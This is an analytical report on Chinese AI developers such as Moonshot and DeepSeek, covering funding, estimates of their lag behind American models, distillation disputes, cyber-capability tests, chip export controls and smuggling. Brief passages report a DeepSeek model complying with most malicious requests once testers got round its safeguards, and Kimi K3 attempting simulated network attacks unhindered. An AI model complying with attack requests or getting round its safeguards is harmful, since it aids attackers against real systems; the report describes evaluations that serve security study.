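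The release still surprised the industry. Gordon (2026) reported in *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model this close to the best American ones for at least another six months. Zhipu's shares fell 40% in two days. A White House official accused Moonshot of training K3 on restricted Nvidia chips, according to *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026; the figure is in Singapore dollars).

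K3.1 Pro followed in October. It came fourth on a general index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, three points behind the leader, as Park (2026) reported in *Chinese AI close on America's heels*. Moonshot promoted the model's ability to create 3D scenes, but developers soon objected that some of the complex examples relied on separate 3D-generation models. On 29 October the company published a guide explaining how K3.1 Pro works with such tools. Using them well is a skill for an agent, but it differs from generating the objects itself. Li reports that the team also had second thoughts about comparing its model so directly with competitors'.

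### Revenue, investors and a planned listing

Moonshot's valuation rose about eightfold in a little over half a year.

| Date | Money raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $500 million | $4.3 billion |
| May 2026 | over $2 billion | about $20 billion |
| July 2026 | $3.5 billion | $35 billion |
| By October 2026 | not public | about $50 billion |

Meituan's investment arm led the May round, and China Mobile took part. Earlier investors include Tencent and Alibaba, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). Alibaba is an unusual backer because its Qwen models compete with Kimi. In 2024 it disclosed paying about $800 million for roughly 36% of Moonshot, though later rounds have reduced that share.

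Moonshot's annual recurring revenue passed $100 million in early March 2026 and $300 million in mid-June. More than 70% of its revenue then came from API sales, according to TMTPost's *Kimi's valuation rises to $31.5 billion*. LatePost's *Moonshot files secretly for a Hong Kong listing* cautions that Chinese AI companies don't always explain whether recurring revenue means only subscriptions and similar steady income, or all recent revenue scaled up to a year. Either way, Moonshot was earning about $25 million a month in June, which is small compared with the $6 billion or more it raised in three rounds from December to July.

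In his letter of December 2025, Yang wrote that Moonshot had over 10 billion yuan ($1.4 billion) in cash and was in no hurry to list. Eight months later it filed confidentially to list in Hong Kong. K3 had made the company more attractive to investors, but it had also brought in more customers than Moonshot's chips could serve, and the company temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers. Moonshot had replaced its overseas holding company with a Chinese one to meet Chinese regulators' requirements. *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO* (Kitson, 2026) reported that Moonshot hoped to list in early 2027 and raise up to $5 billion, although a government data-security investigation could delay this.

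### How Moonshot differs from DeepSeek

Yang has less control over Moonshot than Liang has over DeepSeek. *China's Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026) reported that Moonshot had to ask its shareholders to approve the Hong Kong listing. By contrast, almost none of DeepSeek's outside investors can vote. The three rounds from December to July also gave new investors more than a quarter of Moonshot. Yang still seems to decide what the company works on, and the investors have supported large changes of plan, including the move away from advertising.

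The commercial pressure on Moonshot shows in its prices and its negotiations with cloud companies. It launched K3 at $15 per million output tokens, while DeepSeek charged $0.87 for V4-Pro. K3 is larger and probably costs more to run, but that is unlikely to explain a 17-fold difference. In the summer of 2026 Moonshot was also negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google for a share of what they would earn from hosting Kimi. DeepSeek asks for no such share. It took in about 475 million yuan in the first seven months of 2026, or roughly $10 million a month, less than half of Moonshot's rate in June.

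The two founders also choose research differently. At a conference in January 2026, Yang said that intelligence is not a standard commodity like electricity, because people disagree about what good intelligence is. He therefore thinks a laboratory's "taste" can set its models apart, and he wants Moonshot to develop its models and its agent products together. Liang rules out 3D generation because it is not on his path to AGI, while Moonshot used 3D generation to advertise K3.1 Pro.

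Yang's approach gives researchers early evidence of what users need, but it encourages them to work on abilities that look impressive in a demonstration. Li points out that rivals may offer the same ability within months, which makes it a poor basis for a long research programme. Muon is a counterexample, because Moonshot paid for the work even though no user of Kimi would ever notice it.

### The other venture-backed start-ups

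Lockwood lists six start-ups known as China's "AI tigers": Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax, StepFun, 01.AI and Baichuan. MiniMax went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, a day after Zhipu. It earned $117 million in the first half of the year, and its annualised revenue passed $800 million in August, LatePost reports. StepFun raised more than 5 billion yuan in January 2026 and has sold its models to makers of phones and cars, but the models have attracted much less attention than Kimi. 01.AI and Baichuan stopped competing to pretrain the largest models. Kai-Fu Lee, 01.AI's founder, said in January 2025 that only big companies could afford to keep training them, and his company turned to business software. Baichuan's founder, Wang Xiaochuan, decided that his company was doing too many things and concentrated on medicine. Baichuan built its main medical model of 2025 on Alibaba's Qwen, which saved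 it the cost of pretraining its own.

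## How far Chinese models trail the American frontier

When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, estimates of how far it trailed the best American models ranged from about six weeks to eight months. The people making these estimates had much the same test results but disagreed about which tests to count and how to convert a score into a length of time.

### How to calculate a lag

A capability lag is the time between a US model reaching a level of measured ability and a Chinese model matching it. To calculate one, analysts need a single scale for all models, even though the models have taken different tests and some tests are much harder than others. The usual method comes from school examinations. CAISI (2026), the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. It assumes that the probability of model *i* solving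 task *j* is

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*δⱼ* − *θᵢ*))

Here *θᵢ* is the model's ability and *δⱼ* is the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of succeeding. A computer then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, calculates its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in a similar way.

The table gives Epoch AI's scores for seven leading American models.

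| Model | Released | Months after GPT-5 | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 0 | 150.00 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 3.4 | 153.45 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 4.1 | 154.19 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 6.0 | 155.89 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 6.4 | 156.63 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 6.9 | 157.73 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 8.5 | 159.35 |

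The straight line that fits these points best is

score = 149.79 + 1.095 × months after GPT-5

The analyst scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.53 for K3 from the first test results. The American line reached that level at

(155.53 − 149.79) / 1.095 ≈ 5.24 months

after GPT-5, in mid-January 2026. Moonshot announced K3 11.27 months after GPT-5, so its lag was 11.27 − 5.24 ≈ 6.0 months. The line that scaling01 fitted gave 6.08.

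The decimals overstate the method's precision. K3's preliminary score had a 90% range of 153.87 to 158.21, and the ends of that range give lags of 7.5 and 3.6 months on the same line. Counting back instead to the American models with the nearest scores gave a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months for K3.

The choice of index makes a bigger difference. On Artificial Analysis' general index, scaling01 found a lag of 2.9 months using fitted curves and about 1.5 months using the nearest models. Agents and short programming tasks, where K3 is strong, make up 58% of that index's weight.

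All these figures measure past lags. Chinese developers will need longer than these lags suggest to reach the current American level if American scores are rising faster than Chinese ones. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected organisations and which would score an estimated 161 or so on the ECI. If the trends held, Chinese models would reach that score in March 2027, 11 months after the announcement, with a 90% range from under nine months to over 14.

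### The main estimates

Several of the best-known figures for the gap are percentages or expert opinions. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports one percentage from Stanford's AI Index and another from Bloomberg Intelligence, the financial news company's research arm. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the American think tank, estimates the gap in months. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, makes a narrower comparison, limited to computer attacks.

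| Source | Date | Comparison | Gap | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | Chinese and US models on the ECI | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 | Says little about 2026 |
| Epoch AI | From January 2026 | Open-weight and closed models on the ECI | 4 months on average, or 8 points | Does not compare countries |
| China Daily, on the AI Index | March 2026 | Best model from each country | 2.7% | Does not convert into time |
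| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro and the US trend | About 8 months | Outsiders can't repeat the private tests |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 and the US trend on the ECI | 6.1 months | Uses a preliminary score |
| UK AISI and CAISI | July 2026 | Kimi K3 and the best US models in a simulated attack | 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 | Few tests, all in one field |
| Council on Foreign Relations | July 2026 | Chinese and US models in general | 6 to 8 months | One expert's judgement |
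| China Daily, on Bloomberg Intelligence | October 2026 | Best model from each country | About 3% | Does not convert into time |
| Park, on Artificial Analysis | October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (55 points) and the leader | 3 points | The index favours agents and short programming tasks |

Epoch AI's four-month estimate is relevant to China because the strongest open-weight models of early 2026 were mostly Chinese. A report by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, also put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. But four months seems short for a gap of eight points, which Epoch AI compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those models more than eight months apart, and eight points take about seven months on the line in the worked example. Counting back to individual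 models often gives a shorter lag than using a fitted line, which may explain part of the difference.

CAISI's result for V4-Pro is close to the older average. On its scale, where 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a task, V4-Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4-Pro multiplies the odds by about 12, so it should solve a task about 93% of the time if V4-Pro solves it half the time.

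Among models publicly available in mid-2026, a reasonable central estimate is that Chinese models trail American ones by about six months in general ability. Epoch AI estimates the lag at four months and CAISI at eight.

More recent estimates differ more widely. In October, Zhang Yaqin, who founded an institute for AI research at Tsinghua, told China Daily that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and was now two to three months behind. He did not explain how he measured this, and his earlier figure is well above Epoch AI's maximum of 14 months. On 27 November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, and linked this to export controls, still-maturing chip systems and a crackdown on distillation. Because this warning is about the future, it does not contradict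 a lag of six months now.

### Why percentages make the gap look small

A percentage gap between two scores depends on where the scale starts, which is often arbitrary. Suppose the best model has 1,500 points on a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers, and its rival has 1,460. The rival is 2.7% behind, and on the usual version of such a scale, the best model would win about 56% of votes between the two. If the organisers subtracted 1,000 points from every model, the rival would be 8% behind but would still win the same share of votes.

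Percentage gaps in ECI scores also make models look closer than they are. K3's preliminary score was 2.8% below the 160 points of Claude Fable 5, then the best publicly released American model, even though K3 was about six months behind the trend. The original GPT-4 of March 2023 scored 126, only 20% less than GPT-5.5, though hardly anyone would call those two models close.

A test can't show much difference between two models that both score close to 100%. In CAISI's results, V4-Pro averaged 96% on three mathematics competitions and GPT-5.5 averaged 98%, but on a set of difficult hacking exercises V4-Pro got 32% and GPT-5.5 got 71%. An index made up mostly of tests like the mathematics competitions would show almost no gap, however much better the leading model was at harder work.

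Bloomberg Intelligence's figures put the gap between Chinese and American models' test scores at an average of 10% to 15% over the year before June 2026. The gap then fell from 9% in May to 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). It was about 3% by October, after DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash. Chinese models had clearly improved on these tests, but the figures can't show how much time they had gained on the Americans.

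Measuring the lag in months can also mislead. If American progress stopped, the measured lag of an unchanged Chinese model would grow by a month every month, although the difference in ability would stay the same. If American progress sped up, the difference in ability would grow even if the lag stayed at six months. Customers may care about neither measure. China Daily reported that in the 30 days to 7 October, V4.1-Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models.

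### Disputes over the government tests

DeepSeek's own results put V4-Pro level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI, an American agency, found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI used nine tests, two of which were not public. On one of those two, PortBench, which involves rewriting a program in another language, V4-Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

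High scores on a private test are more reliable than high scores on a well-known one, because developers can't train on a test they have never seen. Critics object that outsiders can't check a private test, and that a government competing with China has an interest in the outcome, though CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results.

CAISI's weighting is more open to question. All five fields count equally, but hacking and abstract reasoning are each measured by a single test, so two tests determine 40% of the final score. V4-Pro did badly on both, and CAISI estimated the hacking score from only some of the exercises. DeepSeek's researchers put their model three to six months behind in reasoning, so their estimate is only a few months from CAISI's.

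Critics also dispute the choice of American models for comparison. When CAISI compared costs, it excluded US models that did much worse on public tests or cost much more per token, which left only the small GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. Comparing it with a small model makes DeepSeek look less advanced than its own results suggest, but the two models had similar ability on CAISI's scale (800 and 749).

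CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek, in September 2025, was openly political. Its announcement quoted the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, saying "American AI dominates". CAISI also found that a comparable American model cost 35% less to use than DeepSeek's best one. Seven months later it reported a cost advantage for DeepSeek, which is some evidence that politics does not decide its results.

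CAISI also tests models for security and censorship. In the first evaluation, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the model agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. It was only modestly more capable than DeepSeek V3.1, although it scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on one of two mathematics tests.

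### The cyber tests of 2026

The joint test of K3 used two kinds of task. The first was to turn each of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser into a working attack, with partial credit for intermediate steps. K3 scored 32% and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The best American models ran arbitrary code on the target in 20 of the 41 cases on average, and K3 never did.

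The second test was an attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of 32 and K3 reached step 17. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it six and seven times. UK AISI and CAISI called K3's results significantly lower but did not convert the difference into months. McGuire interprets it as a lag of about six months.

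The institutes called the assessment preliminary. K3's overall cyber score comes from the browser test alone. K3 tends to use a lot of tokens, so the limit of 100 million per attempt at the network attack may have stopped it early. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results don't show what those models will do for an ordinary user. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so some attackers might find it more useful than a stronger model that refuses.

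Other results suggest that the cyber gap is shrinking. UK AISI says it compared open-weight and closed models on short tasks at four levels of difficulty and on simulated networks. It found that the gap between them narrowed during 2026, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*. In October, an updated version of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash completed 57% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis' cyber index, ranking second among all models, Park reported. The index uses a different set of tasks, so DeepSeek may not have overtaken the American models that beat K3 in July.

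### Models that American companies have not released

Nearly all these estimates compare models that customers can use. But companies finish models before they release them, and they never release some of them. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it and more than three months before the public got a model of the same class. scaling01 thinks that American companies also test for safety more thoroughly than Chinese ones, which could add about a month to the real lag.

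Chinese companies have unreleased models too, so it would be wrong to add the whole delay before American releases to the lag. A proper comparison would use each side's best internal models on the same day, but nobody outside the companies can make it. The American delay probably matters more, because American companies have held back powerful models over fears that people would use them for hacking.

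### What distillation can explain

All three leading American developers and the White House accuse Chinese companies of large-scale distillation. McGuire, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, says this involves sending a rival's model hundreds of thousands or millions of questions. American companies distil their own models to make smaller ones, but their terms of service forbid rivals from distilling them. The White House has accused Moonshot of training K3 on data taken from American laboratories.

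McGuire supports the charge by noting that K3 often calls itself Claude when users ask what it is, and that its writing has much in common with Claude Fable's. Anthropic says it has traced several distillation campaigns to Chinese laboratories.

K3's behaviour is weaker evidence of deliberate copying than it looks. The web contains a great deal of text written by Claude, and a model trained on it may pick up Claude's style and even its name without anyone intending it. The OpenAI answers in V3's pretraining text could have got there the same way. Records of which accounts sent which questions would be better evidence, but the American companies control them.

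ByteDance's Seed, which has renounced distillation, trails DeepSeek and Moonshot in language models. Distillation may have helped its rivals, but Seed's management problems could also explain the gap.

Distillation can supply good examples for post-training, including long solutions to difficult problems. A developer can also use a stronger model to grade a weaker one's answers. Both save money and time. But distillation can't replace the computing power needed for pretraining, and it can't reveal a model's internal design, because the model's answers don't contain it. Methods such as DeepSeek's latent attention and Moonshot's version of Muon came from the laboratories' own research.

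Distillation also can't easily explain cases where the Chinese model matches or beats the American one. K3 came first on a leaderboard for building web pages, ahead of Fable 5, and the two were level at writing fast low-level programs for AI chips. A computer can measure a program's speed, so reinforcement learning can improve a model beyond the one it first learned from.

scaling01 proposes a way to test the charge. American models usually refuse to help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons, so a laboratory that distils them should gain less in those fields than in ordinary programming. GLM-5.2 fits the pattern. It was close to Claude Opus 4.8 on many of the programming tests that Zhipu reported, but matched only the older Opus 4.5 in the British institute's simulated attacks. K3's weak cyber results fit too, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide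 margin* also suggests distillation as a cause.

A laboratory that had put less work into hacking would show the same pattern. V4.1-Flash's high rank in October also counts against the theory, unless DeepSeek found a way round the refusals. Distillation has probably shortened the lag, but nobody has shown by how much. If American companies block it and the lag stays steady, that would suggest distillation mattered little. A growing lag would be harder to interpret, because tighter export controls could also widen the gap.

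### Mathematical discoveries

Unsolved problems in mathematics avoid some weaknesses of tests, because nobody can train on the answers and a model can't reach a maximum score. In July 2026, scaling01 thought it odd that Chinese models had made no scientific breakthroughs if they were really level with American ones. The comparison became much more lopsided that autumn.

In September, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours (Awan, 2026, *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*). In October, the company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 families of open problems, according to Xinzhiyuan's *A mathematical big bang*. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of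 prime numbers. The proof runs to 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs the next day (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Google DeepMind followed in December with a 261-page proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory, according to Xinzhiyuan's *Google's hidden Gemini 4 cracks a Fields Medal-level problem* (2026).

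No Chinese laboratory had announced anything comparable by early December 2026. The nearest result came from Kimi, on a puzzle about drawing as many lines as possible between 124 points without any three points forming a triangle or any four forming a closed loop. According to *The doctoral-level problem Andrew Yao and Yang Zhilin set for AI* (Zheng, 2026), the best known drawing had 629 lines, and Kimi found one with 630.

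This is a new mathematical result, but a much smaller one. A computer can check a drawing of 630 lines in a fraction of a second, so a program can try huge numbers of candidates, whereas a proof of the Riemann hypothesis has to cover infinitely many cases. The puzzle that Kimi worked on also remains open, because a simple counting argument rules out only drawings with more than 687 lines, and one with more than 630 may exist.

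OpenAI's unreleased model had solved an open conjecture a month before a paper on AI and mathematics appeared on 5 November. The paper's five authors included Yang, Moonshot's founder, and Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua. TMTPost ran an article about the paper with a subheading claiming that no model can truly solve an open conjecture.

It is not clear why the Chinese laboratories have no such results. They may have put less effort into research mathematics, and DeepSeek V4's perfect Putnam score suggests they can do well in competitions. But K3 did worse on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems, than GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. The cost of running a model on each problem is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Most of OpenAI's October proofs took its model about three hours each at the computing power of ChatGPT Pro, which a large Chinese laboratory could afford.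 The Chinese laboratories more likely lack a good enough model.

Some Chinese researchers openly acknowledge this kind of weakness. Tang Jie of Tsinghua and Zhipu told China Daily in October that China needed more breakthroughs of its own and fewer improvements to existing approaches. No Chinese model has matched the discoveries yet, so they give only a minimum for the lag in months. By early December, almost three months had passed since OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result without a comparable one from China.

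## Chips and computing power

A laboratory needs chips for much more than the final training run. Researchers first train many smaller models to compare designs. Baidu's researchers found in 2017 that small trials often predict how a larger model will behave, but some problems appear only at scale. For example, when Moonshot used the Muon optimizer to train larger models, their attention scores grew out of control. A laboratory without enough chips for a large trial has to drop a new design or risk using it without that test.

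Reinforcement learning also uses a lot of compute, because the model has to generate its own training data. If it makes 16 attempts at a mathematics problem and each takes 10,000 tokens, it generates 160,000 tokens to learn from one problem. If each attempt is an agentic task that takes a million tokens, it generates 16 million.

Synthetic data, meaning training text that other models write, can cost more than training itself. Writing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, a third of what training on it takes. To generate the 1,000 trillion tokens in Zhu Wenjia's example with a model the size of DeepSeek's V4-Pro would take

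2 × 49 × 10⁹ × 10¹⁵ ≈ 10²⁶ operations,

or ten times as many as training V4-Pro did. A smaller model could write the text more cheaply, but probably not as well.

Liang Wenfeng's view that early research needs only a few chips is plausible for thinking of an idea and trying it on a small model. The chip shortage matters more when researchers have to show that the idea works in a large model. It favours ideas that save computation or show results quickly, and it makes a failed large run harder to accept. It can also change the order of research. Moonshot, for example, put off work on long reasoning partly because it used so many tokens.

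### American export controls since 2022

The United States has changed its rules on AI chips several times.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US requires licences to sell Nvidia's A100 and H100 to China. Nvidia makes the A800 and H800 for Chinese buyers, with slower connections between chips. |
| October 2023 | The US extends the controls to the A800 and H800. Nvidia designs the much weaker H20. |
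| December 2024 | The US restricts sales of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. |
| April 2025 | The US requires licences for the H20 too, but agrees that summer to grant them. |
| January 2026 | The US starts to consider licences for the more powerful H200 case by case. |
| November 2026 | The US extends its controls to data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies. |

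As of late November 2026, an American company with a licence could sell Nvidia's H200 chip to an approved Chinese buyer. Sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips also required a licence, but there were no reports of one being granted. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, says Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers of the H200, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Washington also charged a 25% tariff on chips that passed through the United States on their way to China.

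Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without explanation that the company had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume.

Part of the shortage comes from the Chinese government, which has also limited imports because it wants companies to depend less on American technology. The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). Each company's American licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, while about 600,000 were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's approval.

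### How much computing power each country has

American companies spend far more on infrastructure than Chinese ones. Early in 2026 Amazon planned about $200 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet at least $175 billion and Meta at least $115 billion. ByteDance reportedly planned to spend 160 billion yuan ($23 billion) in 2026, and Alibaba's three-year plan averages about $18 billion a year. The three American companies planned to spend about 12 times as much as the two Chinese ones. These totals include spending on things other than computing, such as Amazon's warehouses. Chinese companies might spend more if they could buy the chips they want.

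Epoch AI has produced the best recent estimate of each country's computing power. It used customs records to trace chips from Taiwan, where manufacturers package nearly all advanced AI chips. Yam News reported in October 2026 that, by this estimate, the United States had acquired 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022, and 78% of the amount added in the first half of 2026. China had about 10% of the computing power but 18% of the chips, so its average chip was about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

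Other estimates differ because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned a share of just over 5% at the end of 2025. Li (2026) reports in *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* that Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering gave China 21% of computing capacity and the United States 46%, but Wu's figures are not specific to AI chips. For AI, a US lead of about seven to one is a reasonable central estimate.

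China may have had computing power equivalent to two to three million Nvidia H100s. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two estimates, by writers who did not compare numbers until they had finished. One added up the supply of chips, converting each type by its peak speed. The other started from demand and got almost the same result, about 2.8 million. The demand estimate involved a lot of guessing, as its author admits, so the close agreement may be partly luck.

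National totals are an imperfect guide to what a laboratory can use, because cloud customers and recommendation systems also use chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five AI developers with the most compute together had less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. If the true share was close to half, they had on average about as much each as all of China. China's computing power is also more scattered. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) reports that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

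### Smuggled chips

Some Chinese laboratories still use chips they bought before the controls, such as the 10,000 A100s that Liang's hedge fund acquired in 2021. But smuggling has probably supplied far more. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s through 2025, about a third of China's total. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

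*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), written for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling, that is 750,000 to a million chips.

Much of the public evidence of chip smuggling comes from trade statistics. China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan says it ships there. Part of the gap has an innocent explanation. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it goes first, so Taiwan's figures for China leave out servers sent through Malaysia. Many servers also contain no restricted chips. But those that came through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which is typical of AI servers and far too much for ordinary ones. These prices make large-scale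 smuggling likely, though they can't show how many chips were involved.

### Traces of Blackwell chips in six models

American officials had accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of using Blackwell chips but had published no technical evidence. On 12 November 2026, Will DePue presented technical evidence in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, using only the model weights that the companies had published.

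DePue's method relies on the random numbers that fill a model at the start of training. A program calculates them from a number called a seed. It divides this work among the chip's processor cores, so the same seed gives a different arrangement of numbers on a chip with a different number of cores. Training changes the numbers but leaves faint traces of the originals. He searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and arrangement for those that matched the traces.

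Six models matched Blackwell chips, which have 148 or 152 of these cores:

- DeepSeek's V4-Flash and V4-Pro
- Moonshot's Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro
- MiniMax-M3
- Ling-3.1-flash, from the payments company Ant Group

Earlier models from the same companies matched Nvidia's older Hopper generation, which includes the H800, H100 and H200.

Chance is a very unlikely explanation. In a search this large, the best accidental match should be about 8 standard deviations above the average, while the strongest match for each of the six models was between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above it. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had said what hardware they used. K3.1 Pro has the same seed as K3 and may be the same model with more post-training, so the six models could come from only five large training runs.

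The analysis identifies the chip that created the first random numbers. A company could have trained the model on other chips, but would have had little reason to. DePue estimates from each model's size that the runs needed roughly 500 to 3,000 Blackwell chips for two to three months, and that K3 needed 2,000 to 3,000. At about $70,000 a chip, the largest cluster would cost $150 million to $200 million. Moonshot raised $3.5 billion in July alone, so access to the chips was probably a bigger obstacle than their price.

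Where the chips were, and therefore whether anyone broke the law, can't be determined from a model's weights. Chinese companies could buy smuggled chips or rent chips in other countries. The price of $70,000 comes from a Wall Street Journal report on one such rental, for which about 36,000 Blackwell chips were being installed in Malaysia for ByteDance to use.

### The new limits on renting abroad

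The November rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting large clusters abroad. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that sellers now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The rule measures computing power by multiplying a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800, and the threshold is 12 million, so a Chinese company may rent the equivalent of about 760 H100s without the seller needing a licence. That is enough computing power for many experiments but far too little to train a model like K3.

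The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or stop serving them. By early December SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Some operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips. One gap may remain, since Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, according to Nanos and colleagues.

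### Huawei's Ascend chips

Huawei's Ascend line is the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia, but Huawei struggles to make enough good chips. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) reports that only a fraction of the processors and memory stacks for the Ascend 950 meet the intended specification. Like Nvidia, Huawei sells imperfect processors as lesser versions of a chip, but it also has to use imperfect memory. It therefore pairs weaker memory with weaker processors and sells many versions of the same chip.

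Memory may limit production more than processors do. Wing VC's *China's Open-Weight Takeover* says the supply of Chinese high-bandwidth memory limits 2026 output to between 250,000 and 300,000 chips of the older 910C class. Wing VC is an investment firm, and its figure is hard to check. If it is right, the year's output would equal roughly 200,000 H100s, a third of the computing power that was waiting in Hong Kong.

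According to the leaked, unconfirmed minutes described by ChinaTalk, Liang said at the investor meeting in May that Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950 chips, fewer than the larger internet companies got. He said DeepSeek was buying from Huawei mainly to support a Chinese hardware industry. The larger companies needed the chips more, he said, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". It is unclear from this remark which rules those chips broke or how DeepSeek got them. But the remark fits DePue's finding that DeepSeek started both V4 models on Blackwell.

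DeepSeek has since made substantial use of Ascend chips to serve customers. On 1 December 2026 it released the code it uses to run V4.1-Flash on the Ascend 950. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reported that, during a two-hour period, the average request contained about 98,000 tokens and half of all answers began within 277 milliseconds. Each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens a second.

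These speeds depend heavily on the cache. iFeng Tech gives a hit rate of 97.2%, so the chips processed only about 2,800 new tokens in an average request. Each chip handled 26,000 new tokens a second at full load. DeepSeek also gives a figure of 930,000 tokens a second, which includes tokens already in the cache.

DeepSeek calculated that each Ascend chip would earn 118 yuan (about $18) an hour at off-peak prices. In October, according to Wallstreetcn, it had reported $38 an hour for its service as a whole but did not specify the chip. If that figure came mainly from Nvidia hardware, an Ascend chip earns about half as much as an Nvidia chip, but the workloads may also have differed.

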